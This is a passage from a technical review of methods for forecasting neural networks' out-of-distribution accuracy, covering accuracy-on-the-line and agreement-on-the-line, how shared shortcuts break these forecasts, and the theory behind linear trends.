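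The table below gives the average error of each method in percentage points. ATC, an alternative method, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of ID answers above it equals the model's ID accuracy, then uses the share of OOD answers above it to estimate OOD accuracy. Plain agreement uses the OOD agreement as the estimate.

| OOD test | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC | Plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
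| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 5.42 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.06 | 2.08 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| FMoW | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| iWildCam | 4.95 | 6.01 | 12.12 | 7.35 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.47 | 8.31 | 11.93 | 6.79 |

Baek and colleagues summarize their method's error as at most 2 points where agreement is on the line, but the error on CIFAR-10.2 is nearly twice that. The method was about as accurate for poor models as for good ones, while ATC did badly on poor ones. This is an advantage for work with pilot models, which are often weak.

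The pilots can also take little compute to train. Fewer than 15 models were often enough, and they could be checkpoints from a single training run. Using only checkpoints, ALine-D had an average error of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNet-V2.

ALine-D requires a model's own answers on the OOD data, so it can only evaluate a model that already exists, whereas ALine-S requires only the model's ID accuracy, which a developer could forecast with a scaling law before training the large model. However, the models evaluated in these tests came from the same set used to fit the agreement line. Like most tests of the accuracy lines, they therefore did not cover forecasts from weak pilot models to much stronger ones.

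### Why the match is special to neural networks

Classifiers other than neural networks also follow accuracy lines, but their agreement usually does not follow the same line. On the foggy CIFAR-10 images, Baek and colleagues found that methods such as logistic regression, nearest neighbors and random forests had accuracies on the same line as neural networks, but agreement between pairs of these models followed lines with different slopes and intercepts.

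Nobody has fully explained the difference, but when a shift lowers accuracy, agreement can fall along the same line only if the models' new errors are sufficiently different. Neural networks start from random parameters, and training can lead them to different solutions. Some simpler methods, such as ridge regression, have a single best solution for a given training set, so models trained with them may make more similar errors.

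In *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023) looked for the source of this variety in the features, or patterns of internal activity, that networks learn. They trained 20 networks on random sets of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and identified each network's features. A few features appeared in many images, and many others were rare. The more images contained a feature, the more networks learned it. Pairs of networks with more features in common also had a higher minimum rate of shared errors.

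They then built a simplified model of how networks learn common and rare features. It reproduces an earlier finding that networks trained in the same way from different random starts agree on ID data about as often as they are correct. It also predicts which data would break this equality. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes one such case, in which images are split by how blue they are to change the balance between common and rare features. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) shows that, in theory, the two lines can have different intercepts even without such a construction.

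### Fine-tuned foundation models

Foundation models are large models that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, often by fine-tuning, which is a short period of further training. Fine-tuned copies of one foundation model share the same pretraining, so they might make too many of the same errors for their agreement to substitute for labels.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways to make the copies differ: giving each copy a different random head (the final layer, which turns the model's internal features into an answer), showing each the training examples in a different order, and training each on a different tenth of the data. The researchers fine-tuned only the head of CLIP for image tests, and all the parameters of two small language models, GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M, for text. The errors below are percentages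 of the true OOD score.

| What differed between copies | CIFAR-10 with image damage | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Sentence inference (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random head | 14.64 | 6.34 | 3.48 | 11.70 |
| Order of the data | 37.01 | 10.30 | 9.59 | 15.40 |
| Choice of training examples | 35.85 | 16.21 | 13.94 | 15.50 |

Only random heads reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the other two methods, the copies agreed almost as often on OOD data as on ID data, so the agreement line lay close to the diagonal and made the shift look less harmful than it was. For networks trained from scratch for up to 200 passes through the data, any of the three methods was enough to make the lines match.

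The CLIP heads are linear classifiers, so linear models can also show the match when they use a pretrained network's features and start from different random weights.

The researchers also combined language models with different pretraining, from OPT-125M to Llama 2 7B. After fine-tuning, the models' accuracies lay on one line, and the agreement line matched it. ALine-D's errors on four shifted question-answering tests ranged from 1.6% to 6.3%. This is encouraging for forecasts across sizes, but the researchers suspect that the models' pretraining data were similar. Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who compared losses without fine-tuning, found that changing the pretraining data substantially moved the curve relating those losses.

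The main comparisons exclude tests on which agreement had an R² of 0.95 or less, and the results on those tests show why a strict threshold is necessary. On CIFAR-100 images with an artificial glass blur, ALine-D's error was 66%, compared with 25% for ATC, even though agreement had an R² of 0.93. The agreement method was also unreliable for models tested without fine-tuning. Agreement was only weakly linear across checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter language model tested this way, so the R² check would have detected the problem.

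Passing the check did not guarantee a precise estimate either. On OfficeHome, which tests whether models recognize household objects across photographs, clip art and paintings, ALine-D's errors ranged from 13% to 18%.

### When models share a shortcut

A shared shortcut can produce a perfect agreement line and a completely wrong forecast. For example, a set of bird classifiers might all answer from the background, except that each gives the opposite answer on a small random share of images. These flips are independent across models, and each model has its own flip rate.

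With the Waterbirds training proportions, a classifier that labels birds by background and misreads the background in 2% of images has an ID accuracy of 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 93.2%. On a conflict test, it is correct only when it misreads the background, so its accuracy is 2%. The agreement between any two such classifiers depends only on how often they misread the background, so it is the same on both tests. All the pairs therefore lie on the diagonal, with an R² of 1, and ALine-S and ALine-D would both predict an accuracy of 93.2% on the conflict test.

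ALine-D fails here because it assumes that the gap between accuracy and agreement on ID data predicts the gap on OOD data. Errors that models share on ID data need not spoil the forecast, because the gap accounts for them. In the bird example, the gap is small on ID data because the shortcut is usually right. On the conflict test, the shortcut gives all the models the same wrong answer, and the gap becomes very large. *Accuracy on the Curve* (Liang, Mao et al., 2023) likewise reports that agreement-based methods systematically overestimate OOD accuracy when the training data contain spurious correlations.

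Training more networks from different random starts may not help. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) notes that models tend to learn the simplest of several equally informative shortcuts. If a shortcut is simple and common, separately trained networks are likely to all learn it.

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%. More accurate models shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company, design and size.

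This is a concern for extrapolation because agreement could overstate accuracy more for large models than for the pilots. But the comparison used one set of questions per leaderboard, so it does not show how shared errors change between ID and OOD data. Shared errors also may not come from shortcuts, since two models that answer correctly can appear to make the same mistake if the answer key is wrong.

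Voting among models fails for the same reason. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

On other tasks, agreement is a useful sign of correctness. *FORUM* (2026) combines the answers of several models that locate objects in images. With one set of models, an answer was correct 31% of the time when only one model gave it, 60% when two agreed and 85% when three agreed. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether models could tell which way the symbols on eye charts pointed. Across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, agreement with the most common answer correlated with accuracy at 0.998.

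That near-perfect correlation also depended on the charts. The models tended to answer "right", and every symbol on one chart pointed right, so the models could agree with each other and with the answer key on that chart without reading the symbols. If the symbols had pointed left, the models might have agreed just as often and been wrong.

### Predictors tested on shortcut datasets

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of label-free predictors. It compares ten methods, including agreement, on 29 OOD datasets and 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it uses rank correlation to measure how well each method orders the models by OOD accuracy. A correlation of 1 means the order was right, 0 means the predictions did not help, and −1 means the order was reversed.

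| OOD test | What changes | Rank correlation for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | Newly collected photographs | 0.996 |
| NICO++ | Backgrounds and conditions | 0.932 |
| PACS | Artistic style | 0.909 |
| Waterbirds | Only waterbirds on land | 0.473 |
| CelebA | Only blond men | 0.162 |
| CheXpert | Only women who are ill | −0.530 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | −0.637 |

The three subgroup tests are Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert. In each, the OOD data are a group that models are known to do badly on because a cue misleads them. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, most blond people in the training data are women, so models learn to use sex as a cue for hair color. Yu and colleagues suggest that predictors fail because the models confidently label blond men as not blond.

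The average rank correlation across the ten methods was 0.06 on Waterbirds, 0.04 on CelebA and −0.25 on CheXpert. A few methods did well on one of these datasets, but none did well on all three. A method based on changes in confidence had a correlation of 0.825 on Waterbirds but −0.752 on CheXpert.

The figures are uncertain because each subgroup dataset had only 30 models, from five training runs for each of six combinations of design and pretraining. For 30 independent models, a rank correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.19, so the CelebA result for agreement is compatible with no relationship. The failure of so many methods is stronger evidence than any single correlation.

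Yu and colleagues tested whether the predictors failed because of the shortcut or because the test contained only one class. They ran five methods separately on each of the seven categories in PACS, where no strong spurious correlation defines the groups. The methods still worked, and agreement's rank correlations ranged from 0.677 to 0.916. The researchers concluded that spurious correlations play a key role in the failures.

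That conclusion fits the bird example, but the experiment changed the dataset as well as the shortcut, and PACS was already an easy case for agreement. A cleaner test would use one dataset, vary only how often the cue matches the label in training, and measure the predictors each time. Agreement worked well on NICO++ even though the backgrounds changed, which suggests that a new background doesn't make the method fail unless the models have learned to use the background as a shortcut.

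On PACS, most of the benchmark's ten methods ranked models less accurately when Yu and colleagues replaced a ResNet-50 with a larger vision transformer. This is weak evidence that the methods work less well on larger models, because the comparison covers only two designs and size may not be the cause.

### What unlabeled data can reveal

A developer has a good reason not to extrapolate if agreement is scattered, but the forecast may still be wrong when agreement follows a tight line, as it was on CIFAR-10.2 and in the bird example. A line close to the diagonal is especially ambiguous. It can mean either that the models share their errors or that the shift does little harm, as with one sentence-inference test in the foundation-model study, where ALine-D's error was only 0.55%.

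Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how much of this shared error a developer can find without labels. When two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both models accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors are independent. If ρ is 0.3, the share rises to about 2.5%.

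Choosing models from different families reduced the correlation but hardly changed the share of false claims that both accepted. For one type of probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity), mixing families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and the share from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another type, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The label-free test uses pairs of opposite claims, such as "x is greater than y" and "x is less than y", where exactly one is true. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. Counting these cases gives a lower bound on shared error, but it misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. A background shortcut would usually cause such errors, since a model that calls a landbird a waterbird can consistently deny that it is a landbird.

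*ODD* (2025) trains a second model, called a critic, to disagree with the evaluated model on the shifted data, and uses the critic to calculate a lower bound on the evaluated model's accuracy. This could help with shortcuts because a critic that recognized the bird would agree with a background classifier on 95% of the training images and disagree with it on every conflict image. Ordinary training does not reward models for differing in this way. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) instead adds an outside foundation model, because evidence from the evaluated model alone can be biased under shift. This helps only if the outside model does not use the same shortcut.

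A few labels can settle the most serious cases. With 50 randomly chosen OOD examples, the standard error of an accuracy estimate is at most about 7 points, which is small enough to tell 93% from 2%. Detecting an error as small as the one on CIFAR-10.2 takes more labels, since a standard error of 2 points requires more than 300. The sample must also contain enough examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. If only 5% of the OOD data are such examples, a random sample of 50 will contain two or three on average.

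## Theory of when models fall on one line

Models can fall on a straight line between ID and OOD accuracy even when a shortcut reverses, provided they all give the shortcut the same relative weight, so a straight line does not prove that a shift is harmless. A toy problem with two features shows why, and what happens when that weight changes with model size.

### A worked example with two features

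Suppose a model sorts examples into two equally common classes using a core feature (the bird) and a shortcut (the background). Both features are numbers that vary independently within each class, each with a standard deviation of 1. The core feature averages +2 in the first class and −2 in the second, and the shortcut averages +1 and −1. In the OOD data, the core feature's distribution is unchanged, but the shortcut averages −1 in the first class and +1 in the second.

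The model multiplies the features by weights w_c and w_s, adds the results, and chooses the first class if the total is positive. Imperfect training also adds random noise with variance τ² to the total. The accuracies are then

Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) = (2w_c + w_s) / √(w_c² + w_s² + τ²)

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (2w_c − w_s) / √(w_c² + w_s² + τ²)

The top of each fraction is the average total in the first class, and the bottom is the total's standard deviation. Dividing one equation by the other removes the noise:

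Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = [(2w_c − w_s) / (2w_c + w_s)] × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)

Models that weight the two features equally therefore lie on a line of slope 1/3, however noisy they are. A noisy model with 80% ID accuracy has 61% OOD accuracy, one with 90% ID has 67% OOD, and a noise-free model has 98.3% ID and 76.0% OOD. A developer who fitted the line to the noisy models could predict the noise-free model's OOD accuracy exactly from its ID accuracy.

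Changing the weights changes the slope. The table shows noise-free models.

| Weight on shortcut ÷ weight on core feature | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Slope of the line through models with these weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (core feature only) | 97.7% | 97.7% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 98.7% | 91.0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 98.3% | 76.0% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 96.3% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Shortcut only | 84.1% | 15.9% | −1 |

The best ID model uses the shortcut, because the shortcut carries information about the training data. Ignoring it lowers ID accuracy by 1 point and raises OOD accuracy by almost 7 points. The top three models differ by only 1 point on the ID test but by almost 22 on the OOD test, so even a perfect forecast of ID accuracy would barely help a developer predict which of them they will get.

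Suppose the pilots weigh both features equally but the large model uses only the core feature. The pilots' line predicts 74.8% OOD accuracy for the large model, but the true figure is 97.7%. If the large model instead gives the shortcut twice the weight of the core feature, the line predicts 72.4% and the true figure is 50%. A gradual change in the weights bends the trend. A probit line through the last two models in the table predicts 71.5% OOD accuracy at 98.7% ID accuracy, which is about 20 points too low for the model in the second row.

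A theory of when models fall on one line therefore has to explain why they would have the same relative weights, or why a shift would make differences in their weights unimportant.

### Shifts that affect all models alike

Older theory bounds the difference between ID and OOD accuracy by a measure of the distance between the two datasets. Such a bound allows OOD accuracy to fall anywhere within a range, so it cannot explain why the two accuracies follow a precise trend when they differ a lot.

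Recht and colleagues sketched an explanation in 2018. Suppose two test sets contain the same easy and hard images in different proportions. If models' accuracy on the hard images is a linear function of their accuracy on the easy ones, then their accuracy on one test set is a linear function of their accuracy on the other. The Waterbirds tests are also mixtures of two groups, and differ mainly in how many birds appear on the "wrong" background. But the imaginary bird classifier scores 95% on both groups, while the background classifier scores 100% on one and 0% on the other. No linear function with a positive slope connects the two groups' accuracies, so models can fall off a common line when the proportions change.

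Miller and colleagues proved a result for the probit scale. In their model, the two classes are clouds of points in d dimensions, centered at μ and −μ, with the same spread σ in every direction. The shift changes the center and the spread:

μ′ = αμ + βΔ, σ′ = γσ

Here α shrinks or stretches the original difference between the classes, Δ is a random direction, and β sets how far the center moves that way. A linear classifier whose weights θ have length 1 has an ID probit accuracy of θ·μ/σ. After the shift this becomes

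Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) × θ·Δ

The first term is a line that all the classifiers share. The second term depends on the classifier, but in many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen without knowledge of it, so θ·Δ is close to zero. With probability at least 1 − δ, the second term is no larger than

(β/γσ) × √(2 log(2/δ) / d)

In one simulation, Miller and colleagues used α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and 100,000 dimensions. If σ is 1, a classifier with 80% ID accuracy should score about 72% OOD, and the 95% bound on that prediction's error is less than 0.2 points. With 100 dimensions, the bound would be about 4.5 points. Nearest neighbors and random forests also followed the line in the simulation, although the proof covers only linear classifiers.

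The proof assumes that the shift direction is independent of what the models learned. A reversed shortcut violates this assumption because the shift acts on a feature that training encouraged the models to use. In the two-feature example, the centers change from (2, 1) to (2, −1), which equals 0.6 × (2, 1) plus a remainder of (0.8, −1.6). The remainder has no effect on a model with weights in the ratio 2 to 1, so that model's line has a slope of 0.6. The remainder lowers the OOD accuracy of models that use the shortcut more than this and raises the OOD accuracy of models that use it less.

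Miller and colleagues describe three other changes after which models no longer fall on one line. Someone who knows the models can choose a shift direction that hurts some of them more than others. Pretraining data can contain information about the shift, which can lift pretrained models above the line. The data's spread can also change unevenly across directions, as when Gaussian noise obscures small features more than large ones. For example, one feature might average ±2 with a standard deviation of 1, and another ±0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A classifier that uses either feature alone is 97.7% accurate. After noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added to both features, the first classifier is 96.3% accurate and the second is 65% accurate.

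The model treats the data as two round clouds of points. Images do not have this structure, and Miller and colleagues did not intend the model to describe them. The model also predicts that the line passes through the origin of the probit plot, where both accuracies are 50%. The CIFAR-10.2 line does not, so the model only partly reproduces even this successful case, though CIFAR-10 has ten classes and the model has two.

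### Models that get the same examples right

*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) derives an approximate line on ordinary axes from similarities between the models' answers. Suppose three models have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each gets right everything that the weaker ones do. The second model then solves an extra tenth of the examples, and the third solves another tenth. A shift can change how common each of these two groups is. The three models lie exactly on a line if the shift multiplies both groups by the same factor, and the line bends if the factors differ.

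The argument uses two conditions:

- **Dominance:** a weaker model is rarely right where a stronger one is wrong.
- **Closeness:** for any three models, each pattern of right and wrong answers (apart from all right and all wrong) is about as common OOD as ID.

Neither dominance nor a limit on the shift is enough alone to put models on one line. With dominance but no limit on the shift, the three models could score 50%, 90% and 90% OOD. With independent errors instead of dominance, they could score 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6% on data as close to the original as ImageNet-V2 is to ImageNet.

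Mania and Sra checked the conditions on 66 ImageNet models. The share of images that the weaker model of a pair got right and the stronger one got wrong was always below 9%, and below 5% for 76% of pairs. On ImageNet-V2, the patterns became at most 31% rarer or 38% more common, apart from allowances of 0.5 and 0.8 percentage points. For three perfectly nested models with ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, a shift of this size can move the middle one at most 5.5 points off the line through the other two. Allowing 5% violations of dominance raises the limit to 8.4 points.

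The theory gives sufficient conditions for models to fall near a line, but real models can fit a line much more closely than it guarantees. The largest deviation among the real models was 4.4 points from a straight line on ordinary axes and 1 point from a probit line. On CIFAR-10.1, some rare patterns became up to 170% more common, which makes the guarantee very weak, yet the models still lie almost perfectly on a line.

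The guarantee is also less useful for forecasting than for describing existing models. It limits how far a model can fall from a line drawn between a weaker and a stronger one, but a developer has to extend a line beyond the strongest pilot, which magnifies any bend. If the pilots have ID accuracies of 60% and 65% and the large model has 80%, the 65% pilot's deviation from the line between the other two models becomes an error four times as large in the forecast for the large model. Under the ImageNet-V2 conditions, the forecast could then be wrong by as much as 19 points even with perfect dominance. The developer would also have to assume that closeness holds for patterns involving the large model, which nobody can measure before training it.

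A shortcut can break the closeness condition even when the models look similar on ID data. With the Waterbirds training proportions, the imaginary bird and background classifiers both score 95%, and the bird classifier is right where the background classifier is wrong on only 4.75% of images. That share is within the range of the ImageNet pairs, so checking dominance on ID test data would not have revealed the problem. When half the birds appear on the "wrong" background, the share rises to 47.5%.

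Mania and Sra leave open why models resemble each other. If the reason is shared training data, a large model trained on other data need not resemble the small pilot models. They suggest that this explains why CLIP differs from other models.

### Width and disagreement in random-feature models

Neither of these theories includes model size. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, studied a simple network whose size can vary. Its first layer computes N fixed random features of the input, and training adjusts only the weights that combine them into a prediction. The network predicts a number, and its error is the average squared difference from the true value.

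The proof assumes covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the rule connecting them to labels does not. It also assumes that the inputs follow a normal distribution and the true rule is linear, and it applies in the limit where the numbers of inputs, features and training examples all grow in proportion. When there are more features than training examples and training doesn't penalize large weights, OOD error is an exact linear function of ID error as N varies.

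The formulas in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* show where the line comes from. With n training examples, the error on either dataset has the form

error = A + B × n/(N − n)

A and B differ between the ID and OOD data but do not depend on the number of features. The factor n/(N − n) is the same for both datasets, so as the network widens, the two errors change together along a line whose slope is the OOD value of B divided by the ID value. The slope is at least 1 for "hard" shifts, which put more of the test data's variation in directions that the training data covered poorly, and at most 1 for "easy" shifts.

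For example, suppose a network with N features and n training examples has an ID error of 0.10 + 0.05 × n/(N − n) and an OOD error of 0.25 + 0.10 × n/(N − n). The errors are 0.15 and 0.35 for a network with twice as many features as training examples, and 0.105 and 0.26 for one with eleven times as many. Both networks lie on the line OOD error = 2 × ID error + 0.05. Widening the network also reduces the gap between the errors, as Tripuraneni and colleagues proved for hard shifts in general. In networks that learn a shortcut, however, extra parameters can lower worst-group accuracy.

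The same analysis helps explain why disagreement between models can stand in for error, and which part of the error it misses. Part of a model's squared error comes from chance in training, and the rest is bias, the error that remains in the average prediction of many separately trained models. The average squared difference between two models trained with different data and different random features is exactly twice the chance part, and doesn't measure the bias. In this setting, only the chance part depends on width, so the lines for error and disagreement have the same slope. Their intercepts can differ because the shift may change the bias. A shortcut that every model learns would add to the bias, so disagreement would not reveal it.

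The match also depends on how the two models differ. Models with separate random features have an exact disagreement line, whether or not they share training data, but models with the same random features and separate training data do not. Penalizing large weights makes the line approximate, and the line disappears when there are fewer features than training examples.

An experiment in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* suggests that label-free checks can mislead. The researchers trained random-feature models on 1,000 images, using 3,000 to 49,000 features, and tested them on damaged images and on Camelyon17. Disagreement followed a line on all three datasets, but error had no clear linear trend, especially on Camelyon17 and a small version of ImageNet. They attributed this to changes in the relationship between inputs and labels, which affect error but cannot affect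 disagreement. Agreement was scattered on Camelyon17 for the networks that Baek and colleagues tested, which would have warned that accuracy might not follow a line, but theory doesn't guarantee such a warning for other kinds of model.

Reversing a shortcut often changes the rule that links inputs to labels. In the two-feature example, an input with a core feature of 0.25 and a shortcut of 1 has a 95% probability of belonging to the first class in the ID data, but 27% in the OOD data. If the core feature always determines the label, as a clearly visible bird does, the rule stays the same and the reversal counts as covariate shift. Even then, the theory assumes that the true rule is drawn at random, rather than tied to one feature that a shortcut usually accompanies.

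The theory also assumes more features than training examples, which may not hold for language models because they usually see far more words of training text than they have parameters. A model family can include both cases, with small pilot models that cannot fit their training data and larger models that can. The most important difference from the theory is that real networks learn their features, so the feature they rely on can change during training.

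### Learning the shortcut before the rule

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves its result for a small network that learns its features. Each example is a list of d values, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, a rule called XOR. Neither value predicts the label alone, so the network has to learn the combination. The third value is a shortcut that differs from the label in a share λ of examples, and the remaining values are noise.

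They trained a two-layer network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a fresh batch of examples. Training goes through three phases:

1. In a very short first phase, each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the neuron's effect on the output.
2. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially, until the network's answers follow the shortcut almost completely. The XOR weights grow at a similar percentage rate but get a much smaller initial push, by a factor of about √d.
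3. For most of training, the network is already confident on examples where the shortcut works, so those examples hardly change the weights. The strong shortcut also suppresses growth in the XOR weights.

By the theorem, as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut is right and 0% where it is wrong. This holds even if the network trains for as long as it would need to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent. The proof requires exceptions to the shortcut to be extremely rare, with λ shrinking faster than 1/log d.

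When exceptions make up a fixed share of the data, the network may eventually learn the rule. In simulations with 100 values and a large enough λ, several neurons learned XOR around step 500. Some neurons then specialized in XOR and others in the shortcut, which the network retained. When exceptions were frequent enough, the network eventually classified both the exceptions and the rest of the data perfectly.

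For a single idealized neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar estimate how long XOR takes to overtake the shortcut:

time = log(√g / w₀) / [2λ(1 − λ)g], where g = log((1 − λ)/λ)

Here w₀ is the initial strength of the XOR weights. If w₀ is 0.001, the time is about 18 units when exceptions make up 10% of the data and about 84 when they make up 1%. The formula ignores interactions between neurons, so the ratio is more informative than the times. Making exceptions ten times rarer makes the shortcut phase more than four times as long.

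Briefly trained pilots could therefore give a misleading trend. Suppose λ is 10%. An untrained model scores 50% on both the ID test and a conflict test. As it learns the shortcut, ID accuracy rises to 90% and conflict accuracy falls to 0%. If it later learns XOR, both reach 100%. Pilots stopped in the shortcut phase would show conflict accuracy falling as ID accuracy rises. Extending that line would predict complete failure on the conflict test for a large, fully trained model, but the trend would reverse once ID accuracy passed 90%.

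Miller and colleagues found that partly trained networks fell on the same line as fully trained ones, but their tests were not designed to reverse a shortcut. A developer who uses short runs to study a shortcut should run the conflict test at several points during training to check whether the result is still changing. A slower fall in training loss does not reliably show that learning is over, because the theory predicts slow learning while the shortcut suppresses the rule.

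The proof is less informative about size. Its conclusion is the same across a wide range of widths, so it concerns training time and the frequency of exceptions. These often change with size, since developers usually train larger models on more data. Real networks also have many layers and may reuse their training examples, and a pretrained network may already recognize the core feature before it is trained on data containing the shortcut. The true rule is also not always harder than the shortcut. The order of learning in the XOR problem is a reason to check pilots, but it does not show that a larger or longer-trained model will recover.

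### Which tests can reveal a shortcut

Many OOD tests show a strong positive line, which is puzzling if shortcuts are common and harmful. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of these tests contain no harmful change in a shortcut. They call such a test misspecified, meaning it cannot measure what researchers use it to measure. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on a shortcut, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold.

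An earlier paper by the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition in words, that the shortcut's OOD correlation with the label must be either reversed or weak enough relative to the noise. The two-feature example shows how weak it must be. Let the shortcut's OOD averages be +k and −k, so that k = 1 means no shift and k = −1 a full reversal. The core-only model always scores 97.7%. It beats the noise-free model with equal weights only if k is below 0.83, and it beats the best ID model only if k is below 0.47. If the shortcut keeps two thirds of its strength, the best ID model, which uses the shortcut, still scores higher OOD, 98.2% to 97.7%.

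Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives an example of this problem in a classifier for collapsed lungs. Many of the X-rays of ill patients showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to detect the tube. Testing the model at a second hospital that also takes X-rays after treatment would preserve this shortcut and could make the model look robust. A useful test needs X-rays taken before treatment.

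On a test that meets the condition, a model can gain ID accuracy by using the core feature better, which raises OOD accuracy, or by relying more on the shortcut, which lowers it. A mixed group of models should therefore show no strong positive trend. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that the correlation can even turn negative when training labels are noisy and the data contain irrelevant or spurious features.

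Salaudeen and colleagues audited datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used collections of OOD tests, and found that most showed accuracy on the line. The FMoW satellite test from WILDS fails as a shortcut test by this standard, as do the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests. Camelyon17 does not show a strong line, but that alone does not make it a good shortcut test, because Gaussian noise also destroyed the line on CIFAR-10 without reversing any known shortcut. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for better tests in natural events, such as a pandemic, that change how a shortcut relates to the label.

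A simulation in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) supports the main argument. It compared a regression model that used only a causal feature with one that used all the features. The model with all the features predicted better when the non-causal features kept their relationship to the label, and the causal model predicted better when that relationship reversed. The study found very little change in this relationship in the datasets that Nastl and Hardt used in 2024 to compare causal predictors with others.

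A positive line still does not prove that a test is misspecified. In the two-feature example, the shortcut reverses completely, yet models with equal weights and different amounts of noise lie on a rising line. Researchers who audited only those models would reject a test that measures the shortcut very well. They can guard against this by adding a model trained not to use the shortcut, for example on data where the cue and the label are unrelated. In the two-feature example, such a model would score 97.7% OOD where the line predicts 74.8%.

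## Test sets that separate the shortcut from the task

A test set can show an almost perfect accuracy line and still contain images that stronger models get wrong more often than weaker ones. Miller and colleagues found such a line on CINIC-10, and *Deconstructing Distributions* (Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) identified 1,000 such images in the same test set.

### Images that better models get wrong

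Kaplun and colleagues tracked how often networks classified each image correctly as the networks trained and their average accuracy rose. Accuracy on many images rose with the average, but on others it fell over part of the range. One ImageNet photograph shows a Dalmatian with a soccer ball. Only the stronger networks recognized the ball, which made them less likely to choose the label "Dalmatian".

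The researchers then built a test set, CIFAR-10-Neg, from images with falling curves:

1. They kept only the CINIC-10 test images that a CLIP model, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, classified correctly. This removed most mislabeled images, whose curves would fall simply because better models recognize the true class.
2. They trained several ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and scored each remaining image by how much its curve fell.
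3. They took the 100 highest-scoring images from each of the ten classes.

As accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 80%, accuracy on CIFAR-10-Neg fell by about 20 points. DenseNet-121 networks showed the same decline, although the researchers had used only ResNet-18 networks to choose the images.

This result contradicts the simple model of skill and difficulty that Recht and colleagues sketched. In that model, a more skilled classifier is more likely to be right about every image, so no set of images can produce a falling trend.

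Unlike networks trained from scratch, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 networks pretrained on ImageNet did better on CIFAR-10-Neg as their CIFAR-10 accuracy rose. CLIP also did well, but partly because the researchers kept only images that a CLIP model classified correctly. A developer who fitted a trend to small networks trained from scratch would predict the wrong direction for a large pretrained network.

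CIFAR-10-Neg does not show which cues misled the networks. Some of its images may involve a shortcut, while others may resemble the Dalmatian photograph, where the stronger networks detected a second real object.

### How the choice of models hides a falling trend

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues found that out-of-distribution (OOD) performance sometimes falls as in-distribution (ID) performance rises, even without selecting test images. They argue that earlier studies missed this pattern because of the models they compared.

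Their main experiment used Camelyon17, the tumor-detection task where Miller and colleagues had found scatter. They started with ten DenseNet-121 networks that the dataset's creators had trained from different random starts. For each network, they retrained only the last layer, from ten random starts and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers in total. Among classifiers built on the same network, those with higher ID accuracy usually did worse at the new hospital. The differences in ID accuracy were small, so the trend was sometimes hard to see.

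To cover a wider range, the researchers also trained classifiers in groups of 24, with a penalty for relying on the same features:

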